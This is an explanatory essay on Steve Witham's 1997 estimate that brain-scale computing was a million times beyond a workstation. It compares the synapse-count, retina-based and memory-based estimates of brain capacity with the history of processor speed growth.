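# Computer speed and memory growth since the 1970s and the million-fold gap to brain-scale hardware

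## The 1997 estimate of a million-fold gap

Computers have become faster and gained memory in every decade since the 1970s, and for nearly as long people have used that growth to forecast when a machine would match the human brain. Most forecasters estimate how much calculating a brain does and how much it stores, compare that with a current computer, and work out how long the usual rate of improvement would take to close the gap. Steve Witham (1997) did this in *Brain on the Back of an Envelope*, a short email sent on 6 December 1997 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who expected large advances in computing, nanotechnology and life extension. He estimated that a workstation of that year had a millionth of the brain's speed and a millionth of its memory, and that it might take 60 years to close the gap in speed and 20 to close the gap in memory.

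The subject had come up because Witham remembered predicting in the late 1970s that computers would be able to simulate a brain in real time "by 2025 or something". Another member, Hara Ra (Gregory Yob, who wrote the early computer game Hunt the Wumpus), remembered doing the same calculation with the same result, and wondered how many others had. Neither gave the old figures. The email contains a new, deliberately rough estimate, with the workstation rounded to the nearest power of ten and the synapse numbers introduced by "say".

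### The brain and the workstation

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on, and a synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next. Witham started from 10^10 (ten billion) neurons and 10^13 synapses, or a thousand synapses per neuron. Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* gives about 86 billion neurons, nearly nine times as many. Witham based both of his totals on the synapses, so the neuron count does not enter either one directly.

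Witham gave each synapse 10 bytes of memory and 100 calculations a second. A byte is eight binary digits (bits), enough to hold one letter or a whole number from 0 to 255. A calculation, or operation, is one elementary processor step, such as adding two numbers. Witham did not say what the 10 bytes would store, but Eugene Leitl's *UPLOAD* (1997), posted to the same list that January, had given each synapse 50 bits, a little over 6 bytes, to record its strength, its signal delay and the neuron at the other end. The 100 calculations match the 100 signals a second that Witham used for neurons elsewhere in the email, so he seems to have assumed one calculation per signal.

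Multiplying by 10^13 synapses, and setting the result against his workstation, gives the whole comparison:

| | Per synapse | Whole brain | 1997 workstation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (operations a second) | 100 | 10^15 | 10^9 | 10^6 |
| Memory (bytes) | 10 | 10^14 | 10^8 | 10^6 |

The whole-brain totals are the brain-scale figures, and the factor of 10^6 in each row is the million-fold gap. The brain needs 100 terabytes of memory, and the workstation has 100 megabytes. The memory and speed gaps are equal because, on these numbers, the brain and the workstation have the same ratio of memory to speed, one byte for every ten operations a second. Other estimates for the brain would change that ratio, and some are very different from these. Leitl's, for example, is 10^20 operations a second, 100,000 times the figure used here.

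### From a gap to a date

Exponential growth means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Call the factor for ten years g, the growth per decade. After t years the quantity has multiplied by g^(t/10), and the machine catches up when that number equals the gap. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

> years to close = 10 × log(gap) ÷ log(growth per decade)

In base-10 logarithms, a million-fold gap is six factors of ten. Tenfold growth per decade would therefore close it in 60 years, and 1,000-fold growth per decade would close it in 20. The doubling time gives the same answers. A million is about twenty doublings (2^20 is 1,048,576), so closing the gap takes about twenty times the doubling time.

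| Growth per decade | Doubling time | Years to close a million-fold gap | Date, counting from 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 60 | 2057 |
| 32 | 2 years | 40 | 2037 |
| 100 | 18 months | 30 | 2027 |
| 1,000 | 12 months | 20 | 2017 |

Witham used growth rates of tenfold per decade for speed and a thousandfold for memory. His contemporaries mostly assumed faster growth in speed. Hal Finney (1997), in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, wrote to the same list two months earlier that performance for a given price was doubling every two years, though he did not expect this to last another decade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was working on the same problem that December. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave 18 months as the standard doubling time for processors and 12 months as the most recent, and used the latter to calculate a thousandfold increase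 in ten years. Witham used that rate for memory, and applying it to speed would have cut his estimate from 60 years to 20.

The projected date is more sensitive to the assumed growth rate than to the estimate of the brain's capacity. Each extra order of magnitude in the gap adds 10 ÷ log(growth per decade) years, which is 3.3 years at thousandfold growth per decade and 5 at hundredfold. Bostrom relied on this when he remarked that raising his upper estimate of the brain tenfold would delay the hardware by only three to five years. At tenfold growth per decade, the same change adds ten years, and Leitl's figure would push the speed date from 2057 to 2107. Raising the growth rate from tenfold to hundredfold per decade takes 30 years off the wait for a million-fold increase, with no change to the brain estimate.

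The same formula gives the growth rate implied by the prediction that Witham remembered from the late 1970s. He took a 1977 computer to be a hundred times slower than a 1997 one, so the gap in 1977 was a factor of 10^8. Closing it by 2025 would take growth by a factor of about 46 per decade, well above the factor of 10 he assumed in the email. In the 1970s he must have assumed a lower estimate for the brain, a bigger computer, or faster growth, but he did not say which.

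### The evidence for the two rates

For speed, Witham offered one comparison, followed by a question mark: 2 MHz in 1977 against 200 MHz in 1997. These are clock rates, in millions of processor cycles per second, and they rose a hundredfold in two decades, or tenfold per decade. But the brain-scale figure counts operations, and a processor may complete several operations in one cycle or take several cycles to complete one. At 200 MHz, his own workstation would have to complete five operations per cycle to reach 10^9 a second, or 1.6 if the total is rounded as generously as possible. If the chips of 1977 completed fewer per cycle than that, speed had grown by more than the clock rate, and his own method would give a date earlier than 2057.

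He offered no evidence for memory growth. He introduced the thousandfold increase with an "if", and projecting it back from 10^8 bytes would give a 1977 computer 100 bytes, which is implausible.

### Per chip, per machine and per dollar

Moore's law originally described the density of circuits on a microchip, not computer speed. Bostrom recounts that Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that this density was doubling every year, and in 1975 predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Bostrom thought it more useful to restate the law as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, known as price-performance, because engineers might find ways to add power other than shrinking transistors.

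Growth per machine can differ greatly from growth per dollar. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1970s his field worked on million-dollar computers running at about 1 MIPS, a million instructions per second. By the mid-1980s it was still working at 1 MIPS, but on workstations costing tens of thousands of dollars. Growth per machine over the decade was therefore a factor of 1, or no growth, and the formula has no answer because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Growth per dollar was a factor of between 10 and 100, even before correcting for inflation. After 1990 prices settled, as Moravec (2000) describes in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, and the power available to a research robot rose from 1 to 1,000 MIPS in about ten years.

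Moravec also arrived at a "millionfold gap", between the human brain and a personal computer of 1999, but he expected it to close within two or three decades, while Witham expected 60 years. Moravec used a lower figure for the brain and a slower machine, so the factor was the same, and the forecasts differ because of the growth rates behind them. Witham tracked clock speed. Moravec tracked computing power for a given price, which by his account had doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Those rates correspond to the 30-year and 20-year rows of the table.

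The forecast date for brain-scale hardware depends on the budget as well as on the growth in computing per dollar. Finney quoted an earlier forecast from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which Moravec expected computing power fit for human-level AI before 2010 in a $10 million supercomputer and by 2030 in a $1,000 personal computer. The prices differ by a factor of 10,000 and the dates by twenty years, so the trend behind both dates is a 100-fold increase in computing per dollar each decade. Witham's dates are for a single workstation-class machine, though he took his evidence on speed from a chip's clock rate and gave no prices.

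### Why the later date governs

A computer needs both enough memory and enough speed to simulate a brain in real time, so the later of the two dates determines when it can do so. At Witham's growth rates, a workstation of 2017 would have the required 10^14 bytes but would perform only 10^11 operations a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed needed. Simulating one second of brain activity would take 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. The real-time simulation he had predicted in the 1970s would have to wait until 2057. If memory had grown more slowly than speed, the machine would have had to fetch most of its synapses from elsewhere at every step, which would have caused the delay.

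Opinion has changed on whether speed or memory will be the last to reach brain scale. Bostrom argued in the 1990s that one could more or less ignore memory. He wrote that computers had always had roughly one byte of memory for each operation per second, while a synapse passing a hundred signals a second probably needed only about one byte. A computer fast enough for the brain would therefore have memory to spare. Experience with large simulations has since pointed to the opposite conclusion. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that for brains on the scale of a mammal's, the main hardware limits are now memory capacity and the connections between processors, rather than raw processing power.

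### A thousand computers instead of one

Witham saw a way around the 60 years, which was to use more machines. After 30 years of tenfold growth per decade a PC is 1,000 times faster, and 1,000 such PCs working together supply the other factor of 1,000. That brings the speed date forward to 2027. In the formula, a number of machines N divides the gap before the logarithm:

> 10 × log(10^6 ÷ 10^3) ÷ log(10) = 30 years

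At this rate, every tenfold increase in the number of machines saves ten years. This calculation assumes that the work divides evenly, that a network can carry the signals between the machines, and that someone will buy 1,000 computers. Witham knew that carrying the signals was a problem and estimated it separately. Saving thirty years this way requires spending more money, since what one dollar buys still grows at the same rate.

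In 1974, Moravec proposed a far more extreme version of this. He then estimated that the brain performed only 10^12 operations a second, and he suggested linking a million of the new single-chip computers, each capable of about a million operations a second. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could do it in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he saw that nobody would pay for it.

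If memory really grew a thousandfold every decade, each of the thousand PCs would hold 10^17 bytes in 2027, a thousand times what the whole brain requires. Witham noticed that the memory for a brain would then take up a thousandth of one computer, "a fraction of a chip!?", but he did not pursue the point. The same PC would manage only 10^12 operations a second, so at one byte per operation it would need more than a day to read through its own memory once. It is hard to see why anyone would build such a machine. If Bostrom was right that memory and speed had always grown at roughly the same rate, the separate rates for memory and speed could not both hold for long.

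Witham ends the email by considering chips made specially for simulating brains. He thought they might be slower to arrive, because designing and building a chip is harder than programming a PC. But he thought they might also already be an industry by 2027, having started a decade earlier in insect-robots and spy cameras.

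## Where the brain-scale figures come from

Witham reached 10^15 operations a second by counting synapses and the signals they pass, and most published estimates of the brain's computing power use this method. A few people have instead taken a piece of nervous tissue whose job a program can already do, worked out how much computing the program needs, and scaled that up to the size of the brain. This second method has usually produced a lower figure. It estimates the computing needed to get the same results as the brain by any method a programmer can find, while counting synapses estimates the computing needed to imitate the brain's parts.

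### Counting synapses and signals

Bostrom made the same kind of count in 1997, assuming 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second at every synapse and 5 bits of information per signal. He treated each bit as one operation, which gives 2.5 × 10^17 operations a second, and he wrote this as 10^17. His unrounded figure is 250 times Witham's because he assumed 50 times as many synapses and five times as many operations per signal; both used 100 signals a second. Bostrom thought the true figure could not be much higher than 10^17 and might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise.

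In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 signals a second each to get 10^16 signals a second. He then checked this figure against the brain's energy supply. A nerve impulse travels along an insulated fibre by jumping between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart, and he calculated that each jump uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules. The brain uses about 25 watts, and Merkle allowed 10 of them for useful computation, which is enough for at most 2 × 10^15 jumps a second.

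To convert jumps into synapse operations, he needed the typical distance between synapses, which textbooks did not usually give. He reasoned that a person can recognise an image in a tenth of a second, and that in this time a signal can cross at most 100 synapses, at a millisecond each, and travels about 100 millimetres. That gives one synapse per millimetre and 2 × 10^15 synapse operations a second, a fifth of his count. The energy figure does not depend on how many synapses the brain has, so it is a useful check on that count.

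Both of Witham's inputs now need correcting. Zanichelli and colleagues place 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cerebellum and about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Synapses are harder to count, and estimates for the whole brain run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15). Witham's figure of 10^13 synapses was therefore 10 to 100 times too low. The most precise estimate, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex.

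His figure of 100 signals a second was an even larger overestimate. Neurons can fire that fast, but in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith argued for an average of 0.1 to 1 a second. He gave most weight to the energy that firing uses, from which the neuroscientist Peter Lennie had estimated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 signals a second. At 1.8 a second they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 more than the whole body. Electrodes also tend to pick up the busiest cells, so direct recordings may overstate the average. The recordings from human patients that Zanichelli and colleagues cite often average 0.5 to 4 signals a second, somewhat above Carlsmith's range.

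| | Witham, 1997 | Bostrom, 1997 | Merkle, 1989 | Current values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^13 | 5 × 10^14 | 10^15 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Signals a second at each | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Operations a second | 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 10^16 | 10^13 to 10^15 |

Witham underestimated the number of synapses and overestimated the number of signals. These errors largely cancel, so his total is at the top of the current range. Bostrom's synapse count still looks reasonable, so it doesn't offset his overly high firing rate, and his total is too high.

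### What one signal costs

The last column of the table allows one operation per signal, the input that experts dispute most. Carlsmith argues that one is enough because a signal arriving at a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a program can copy that with a single addition. He counted floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOPS is the number of these operations per second. He guessed that 8 bits of precision would be adequate, compared with 32 in a standard floating-point number.

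Real synapses are more complicated because the voltage change builds and fades over several milliseconds. One estimate that Carlsmith discusses allows 40 operations for modelling this. Two of the experts he consulted thought a model could summarise the process with little computation or leave it out. A full model must also compute when each neuron fires and how synapses change with learning. With these included, Carlsmith found a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOPS is enough to match the brain's performance, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is necessary at under 10%. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's 20 watts or so could power at most about 10^22 erasures a second, a physical limit far above his plausible range.

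Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He compared this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. That many bricks is enough to build a bridge, but a better design might use fewer. He also assumed that the computer would have all the memory and communication it needed, so a machine that reaches his figure could still fall short if it lacked either.

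The experts he interviewed disagreed partly about where the burden of proof lies. Those who started from simple models that had worked wanted evidence that more detail matters, while those who started from the chemistry of the cell wanted evidence that a simple model leaves out nothing important. There is little evidence to settle the disagreement. Neuroscientists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but in 2020 nobody had a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 models could reproduce specific behaviours.

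Agreement among the counts is weak evidence that they are right. As Carlsmith points out, they share a method and differ mainly in the synapse numbers and firing rates they assume, so if the method is wrong, all of them are. Recent papers have stayed close to the older figures. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOPS, give or take a factor of ten. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses 10^15 and argues that the part of the brain needed for a mind could be a tenth of the whole or less. The cerebellum has most of the neurons but contributes little to thought, and people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can function normally.

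### More detail, more computing

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the hardware needed to run a software copy of a particular brain, faithful enough to behave like the original. They did not know how much of the brain's biology the copy would have to include, so they made a separate estimate for each level of detail.

| What the model tracks | Speed (FLOPS) | Memory (terabytes) |
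|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| Individual neurons and their signals | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Voltages in separate parts of each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| Every molecule | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 |

The least computationally demanding level in the table uses the same arithmetic as Witham's estimate, with 10^13 connections each performing one operation 100 times a second. But these connections join 10^8 groups of about a thousand neurons, whereas Witham's were individual synapses. By the table's estimates, the brain-scale figure for speed would support a much coarser model than he had in mind.

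Participants in the workshop behind the study thought a faithful copy of a brain would need more computing power. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the three levels they found most plausible as 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOPS. These figures come from an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend a workshop on copying brains, so they are weak evidence of what neuroscientists in general believe.

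Much of the gap between Carlsmith's 10^15 and Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18 for individual neurons comes from how often each synapse is updated. Carlsmith counted computation for a synapse only when a signal arrives. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed a simulation that moves forward in fixed steps and updates every synapse at every step, whether or not a signal has arrived. With 10^15 synapses and 1,000 steps a second, that is 10^18 updates a second, compared with at most 10^15 signals. They also allowed ten operations per update, which should have given 10^19 operations a second. Carlsmith noted that the published 10^18 does not seem to fit their inputs.

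Zanichelli and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 and still called the hardware requirements radically uncertain. The simpler of their two cases treats a neuron as a single unit that adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold, which takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. For 86 billion neurons, that is 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOPS before adding the synapses, which often take more computation than the neurons. The more detailed case divides each neuron into five parts and models the channels that let charged atoms through the cell membrane. Even with only one such part, a neuron can take more than a thousand operations per simulated millisecond, which comes to roughly 10^17 FLOPS for the whole brain.

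Neither case includes long-term changes to synapses, so the simulated brain could not form new memories. The study found that simulating a human brain would take a large cluster of processors in either case, but that the largest AI clusters would be big enough. *CerebroSim* (2026) reports that a simplified model has already run on 14,012 graphics processors, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which is less than half the lowest current synapse count for the human brain.

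Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when signals arrive would cut the computation needed by a few orders of magnitude. It would reduce the memory needed by much less, because the computer would still have to store the idle synapses.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the retina to estimate the computer speed equivalent to a given amount of nerve tissue. Researchers understand the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, better than almost any other part of the nervous system. It also finds edges and movement in an image, as robot vision programs do.

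About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. In Moravec's experience, a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. He estimated that the whole brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina.

> Retina: 100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS
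>
> Brain: 10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 is a tenth of the brain-scale figure, and it depends heavily on his choice of volume as the measure of size. He gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, so scaling by neurons would give 10^12, a hundred times less. Merkle did scale by neurons. His estimate of the retina's computing was ten times Moravec's, and he took the brain to have 100 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which gave 10^12 to 10^14. It is not obvious which ratio is right.

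Moravec cited chess as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS on its specialised chips, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. If Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, the two should have been evenly matched, as they nearly were. But Moravec had no measurement of how much of his brain Kasparov used for chess, so the match shows only that Moravec's figure is not absurd.

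The retina may also not be typical of the brain. Bostrom argued that if anything it should be more efficient than the rest, since detecting edges is a basic task that evolution has had a long time to refine. In that case the estimate would be too high. Carlsmith gave retina-based estimates less weight than counts, because the vision programs may not do everything the retina does and the rest of the brain may work differently. Some newer artificial neural network models of retinal neurons point to higher figures, though he regarded them as weak evidence.

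At 10^14 instructions a second, a computer could spend 1,000 instructions a second on each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec accepted that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure assumed efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of a group of about a thousand neurons, which programmers can write only if they know what that function is. Bostrom pointed out that if they can learn this only by first simulating a whole brain, the efficient programs will come too late to help build the first brain-scale machine.

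### A different million in the 1970s

Moravec had been comparing computers with nervous systems for two decades by then. In the 1970s he also concluded that computers were about a million times too slow, but the computer he had in mind was far slower than Witham's. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) used the KA-10 model of the PDP-10, then the standard machine in AI research. The KA-10 cost about half a million dollars new and ran roughly a million instructions a second.

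Moravec began with vision. Filtering a million-pixel picture to bring out its edges took a PDP-10 at least 160 seconds. Moravec assumed that the visual part of the brain performs a thousand such operations on each image, because it is about a thousand times thicker than the layer of neurons that performs one. At ten images a second, that makes 10,000 operations every second, which would take a PDP-10 1.6 million seconds. Matching human vision in real time would therefore require 1.6 million PDP-10s. He then lowered the estimate to about 100,000, reasoning that a program could skip parts of the picture.

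For the whole nervous system he made a count, but of neurons alone. He measured computing power by how many different states a system could move to next, expressed in bits, divided by the time the move takes:

> computing power = log₂(number of possible next states) ÷ time for one step

Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or silent and able to switch once a millisecond. That gives 40 billion bits per millisecond, or 40 × 10^12 bits a second. By the same measure, the KA-10 processor managed about 8.5 million bits a second. The ratio is 4.7 million, which he rounded to about a million.

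This measure counts bits rather than operations, so 40 × 10^12 cannot be compared directly with Witham's 10^15. But 4.7 million KA-10s would run about 4.7 × 10^12 instructions a second, about 1/200 of Witham's figure and 1/20,000 of Bostrom's 10^17. Moravec left out the synapses and treated each neuron as a single switch.

The table lists his figure of a million beside the two figures from the 1990s. Its speed for the personal computer comes from Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, which puts a 1997 machine at just over 100 MIPS.

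| Machine | Operations or instructions a second | A million times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| KA-10, in Moravec's 1978 essay | 10^6 | 10^12 |
| Personal computer of 1997 | 10^8 | 10^14 |
| Witham's workstation of 1997 | 10^9 | 10^15 |

Computers became a thousand times faster between the KA-10 and Witham's workstation, but the estimate of the brain's speed rose by about as much, so the gap was still a million-fold. The KA-10 was a billion times too slow by Witham's figure for the brain, while Witham's workstation was only about 5,000 times too slow by Moravec's 1978 figure.

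### Bytes per synapse

Moravec and Witham both estimated the brain's memory at 10^14 bytes, but from different assumptions. Witham assumed 10^13 synapses with 10 bytes each. In his 1998 paper, Moravec assumed 10^14 synapses with one byte each, reasoning that a synapse can settle into a number of distinguishable states. He chose the byte for convenience and cited no measurement to support it.

In 2015 Bartol and colleagues estimated how many bits a synapse can store from the number of synapse sizes that could be told apart. Carlsmith reports their answer as at least 4.7 bits per synapse, or about 26 sizes, with no upper limit given. Size matters because bigger synapses are reliably stronger, as Holler and colleagues showed in 2021 by combining electrical recordings with electron microscopy in the mouse cortex.

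Other methods give lower estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom collected figures of 3 to 5 bits from the geometry of neurons, about 1 bit from mathematical models of memory, and 0.25 bits for the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum.

If each of the neocortex's 164 trillion synapses stored 4.7 bits, together they would hold 96 terabytes, close to the 100 terabytes in the brain-scale figure. At 0.25 bits each, they would hold about 5 terabytes.

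A simulation has to store which neurons each synapse connects as well as the synapse's strength. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, about eight times as many as the strength does. Software often uses many bits for the strength too. *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight resolution* (2021) describes NEST, a widely used simulator that stores each synapse's strength in 64 bits and its delay in 24. Together these take 11 bytes, close to Witham's 10. BrainScaleS, a system that imitates neurons with analogue circuits on a silicon wafer, uses 6 bits for the strength.

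Estimates that include the wiring are well above the brain-scale figure of 10^14 bytes. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* allows about 100 bits per synapse for its connections, strength, type and position. For 170 trillion synapses, that is about 2 petabytes, or 20 times the brain-scale figure. Sandberg and Bostrom's model of individual neurons needs 8 petabytes, because they assumed 10^15 synapses with 8 bytes each.

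A much larger figure, 1.12 × 10^28 bits, looks like a mistake. Sandberg and Bostrom give it for a model that divides each neuron into 10,000 parts, and Zanichelli and colleagues repeat it as the top of the range for storage. The inputs are 10^11 neurons, 10^4 parts per neuron and 14 bytes per part, which multiply to 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes. The published figure is too high by a factor of 10^11, as if someone had multiplied by the number of neurons twice.

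### What people remember

The psychologist Thomas Landauer measured how much people retain, without considering synapses. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the work, which Landauer published in 1986. Landauer analysed his own and other people's experiments, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took tests, often true-or-false or multiple-choice, so that even a vague memory would help. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to show how many correct answers came from guessing. Landauer converted the difference between the two groups' scores into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

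Landauer's result was close to two bits a second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime this adds up to somewhat more than 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes. The brain-scale figure is 8 × 10^14 bits, nearly a million times more. Witham's workstation had 10^8 bytes (8 × 10^8 bits) of memory, so on Landauer's estimate the million-fold gap in memory had almost disappeared by 1997.

Merkle thought the low figure made the brain look easier to match, but Landauer's tests did not cover skills such as riding a bicycle, or the short-term memory used in thinking. If the brain has 10^14 synapses, his total is about one bit for every 100,000 of them. Either the brain stores memories very redundantly, or most synapses serve functions the tests did not measure, such as vision and movement control. A brain simulation would have to include those synapses either way. Landauer's figure is more relevant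 to a machine that only has to store what a person knows.

### How far each estimate moves the date

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a tenfold increase in complexity would delay brain emulation by about five years, and concluded that exact numbers were unnecessary. Their conclusion is reasonable for disagreements over the number of synapses, but less so for disagreements over the level of detail. Simulating the voltages inside each neuron takes 10^7 times as much computing as simulating groups of neurons, which adds 35 years at hundredfold growth per decade.

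The table shows how many years each estimate would add to or subtract from the wait for hardware to reach the brain-scale figures, at three rates of growth per decade.

| Estimate | Compared with the brain-scale figure | Growth of 10 | Growth of 100 | Growth of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each extra factor of ten** | × 10 | +10 | +5 | +3.3 |
| Speed: current count, low end (10^13) | ÷ 100 | −20 | −10 | −6.7 |
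| Speed: Moravec's retina estimate (10^14) | ÷ 10 | −10 | −5 | −3.3 |
| Speed: Bostrom's count (10^17) | × 100 | +20 | +10 | +6.7 |
| Speed: individual neurons (10^18) | × 1,000 | +30 | +15 | +10 |
| Speed: voltages within neurons (10^22) | × 10^7 | +70 | +35 | +23.3 |
| Memory: Landauer's estimate (10^9 bits) | ÷ 800,000 | −59 | −29.5 | −19.7 |
| Memory: individual neurons (8 petabytes) | × 80 | +19 | +9.5 | +6.3 |

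## How fast processors grew from the 1970s to 1997

Witham based his growth rate for speed, tenfold per decade, on clock rates, which did rise at about that pace between the 1970s and 1997. Computers gained speed much faster, because each new design also did more work per cycle. Computing per dollar grew slowly until the mid-1980s, then faster than either clock rates or computer speed.

### Work done in each cycle

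A processor's speed depends on its clock rate and on how many cycles it needs for each instruction. The economist William Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, gives the relation as

> MIPS = clock rate in hertz ÷ (cycles per instruction × 1,000,000)

A 10 MHz processor that needs five cycles per instruction runs at 2 MIPS. Engineers can raise that figure with a faster clock or fewer cycles per instruction, and until the 1990s they did both. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes faster clocks as a major part of past improvement, though clock rates had stalled by then.

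Processors can do more per cycle by using wider words, which are the groups of bits they handle at once. The Apple II of 1977 had a processor with 8-bit words. To add two 32-bit numbers, it had to load, add and store them one byte at a time, which took 13 instructions and at least 38 cycles. A 32-bit processor adds them with a single instruction.

Pipelining splits the handling of an instruction into stages, so the processor can start the next instruction before it finishes the current one. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data and instructions close to the processor, so the processor spends fewer cycles waiting for main memory. Some processors can also start several instructions in the same cycle. Intel's Pentium, a common PC chip of the mid-1990s, had a five-stage pipeline, could start two instructions per cycle, and held 8 kilobytes of instructions and 8 kilobytes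 of data in its caches, according to *Personal Computer CHIPLIST 9.9.4 part 4 of 5* (1998), an online guide to PC chips.

The gain in work per cycle is easiest to see in chips with the same clock rate. In McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, which lists the speeds and prices of hundreds of computers, Intel's 386 ran at 4.3 MIPS at 33 MHz and its successor, the 486, at 11.1. At 66 MHz, the 486 ran at 25.6 MIPS and the Pentium at 64. Each new design did about two and a half times as much work per cycle as the one before. Machines from different makers could also run at the same speed despite very different clock rates. A 99 MHz Hewlett-Packard workstation of 1992 and a 200 MHz Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) machine of 1993 both ran at 135 MIPS.

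### A 1977 microcomputer and a 1997 desktop

An 8-bit instruction does less than a 32-bit one, so a raw count of instructions is a poor way to compare an Apple II with a Pentium. Nordhaus likens it to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute. Researchers usually time both machines on benchmark programs and express the results relative to a standard computer. By convention, that computer is the VAX-11/780, a DEC minicomputer from the late 1970s, which counts as 1 MIPS. McCallum's figures use this scale.

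For the 1997 desktop, the table uses a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, which has the same clock rate as Witham's workstation.

| | Apple II, 1977 | Pentium Pro desktop, 1997 | Increase in 20 years | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 1 MHz | 200 MHz | 200 | 14 |
| Work per cycle (MIPS per MHz) | 0.023 | 1.61 | 70 | 8.4 |
| Speed | 0.023 MIPS | 322 MIPS | 14,000 | 118 |

Measured in orders of magnitude, more than a third of the growth in processor speed came from more work per cycle, which clock rates don't measure. Work per cycle rose with every generation between the 1970s and 1997. In McCallum's list, it was 0.05 MIPS per MHz for an IBM PC/XT of 1983, 0.13 for a Dell 386 of 1987, 0.35 for a Dell 486 of 1990 and 1.03 for a Dell Pentium of 1993.

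The figure for the Apple II is a plausible estimate, since a 1 MHz processor that takes 38 cycles per 32-bit addition can do about 26,000 a second, or 0.026 million. The choice of desktop affects the growth rate more. The Pentium Pro was a fast chip, although it had been on sale since 1995. Using Moravec's figure for a 1997 personal computer, just over 100 MIPS, would lower the growth to a factor of about 66 per decade.

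Witham started from 2 MHz in 1977, the clock rate of the Altair 8800, a 1975 kit computer. McCallum estimates the Altair's speed at 0.028 MIPS, only about a fifth higher than the Apple II's, which had half the clock rate. Starting from the Altair's speed rather than its clock rate gives 107-fold growth per decade instead of Witham's tenfold. His figure for the workstation is more defensible, because 322 million instructions a second does round up to 10^9 on a logarithmic scale, though barely.

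Processor speed grew at a similar rate in tests of arithmetic on decimal numbers. *Growth in computational power*, a web page from the late 1990s, tracked how fast PCs solved a set of 100 linear equations, a standard test called LINPACK. Their speed on this test had risen about a hundredfold per decade, to more than 100 million floating-point operations a second.

Gwennap (1995), in *Processor Performance Climbs Steadily*, found slower growth for Intel's chips alone. In the 15 years from the 5 MHz 8088 of 1979 to the 100 MHz Pentium, clock rates rose 20-fold and speed on whole-number calculations about 200-fold, or 7.4-fold and 34-fold per decade. The growth in speed increased from about 40% a year before the 486 to 50% a year after it, or from 29-fold to 58-fold per decade.

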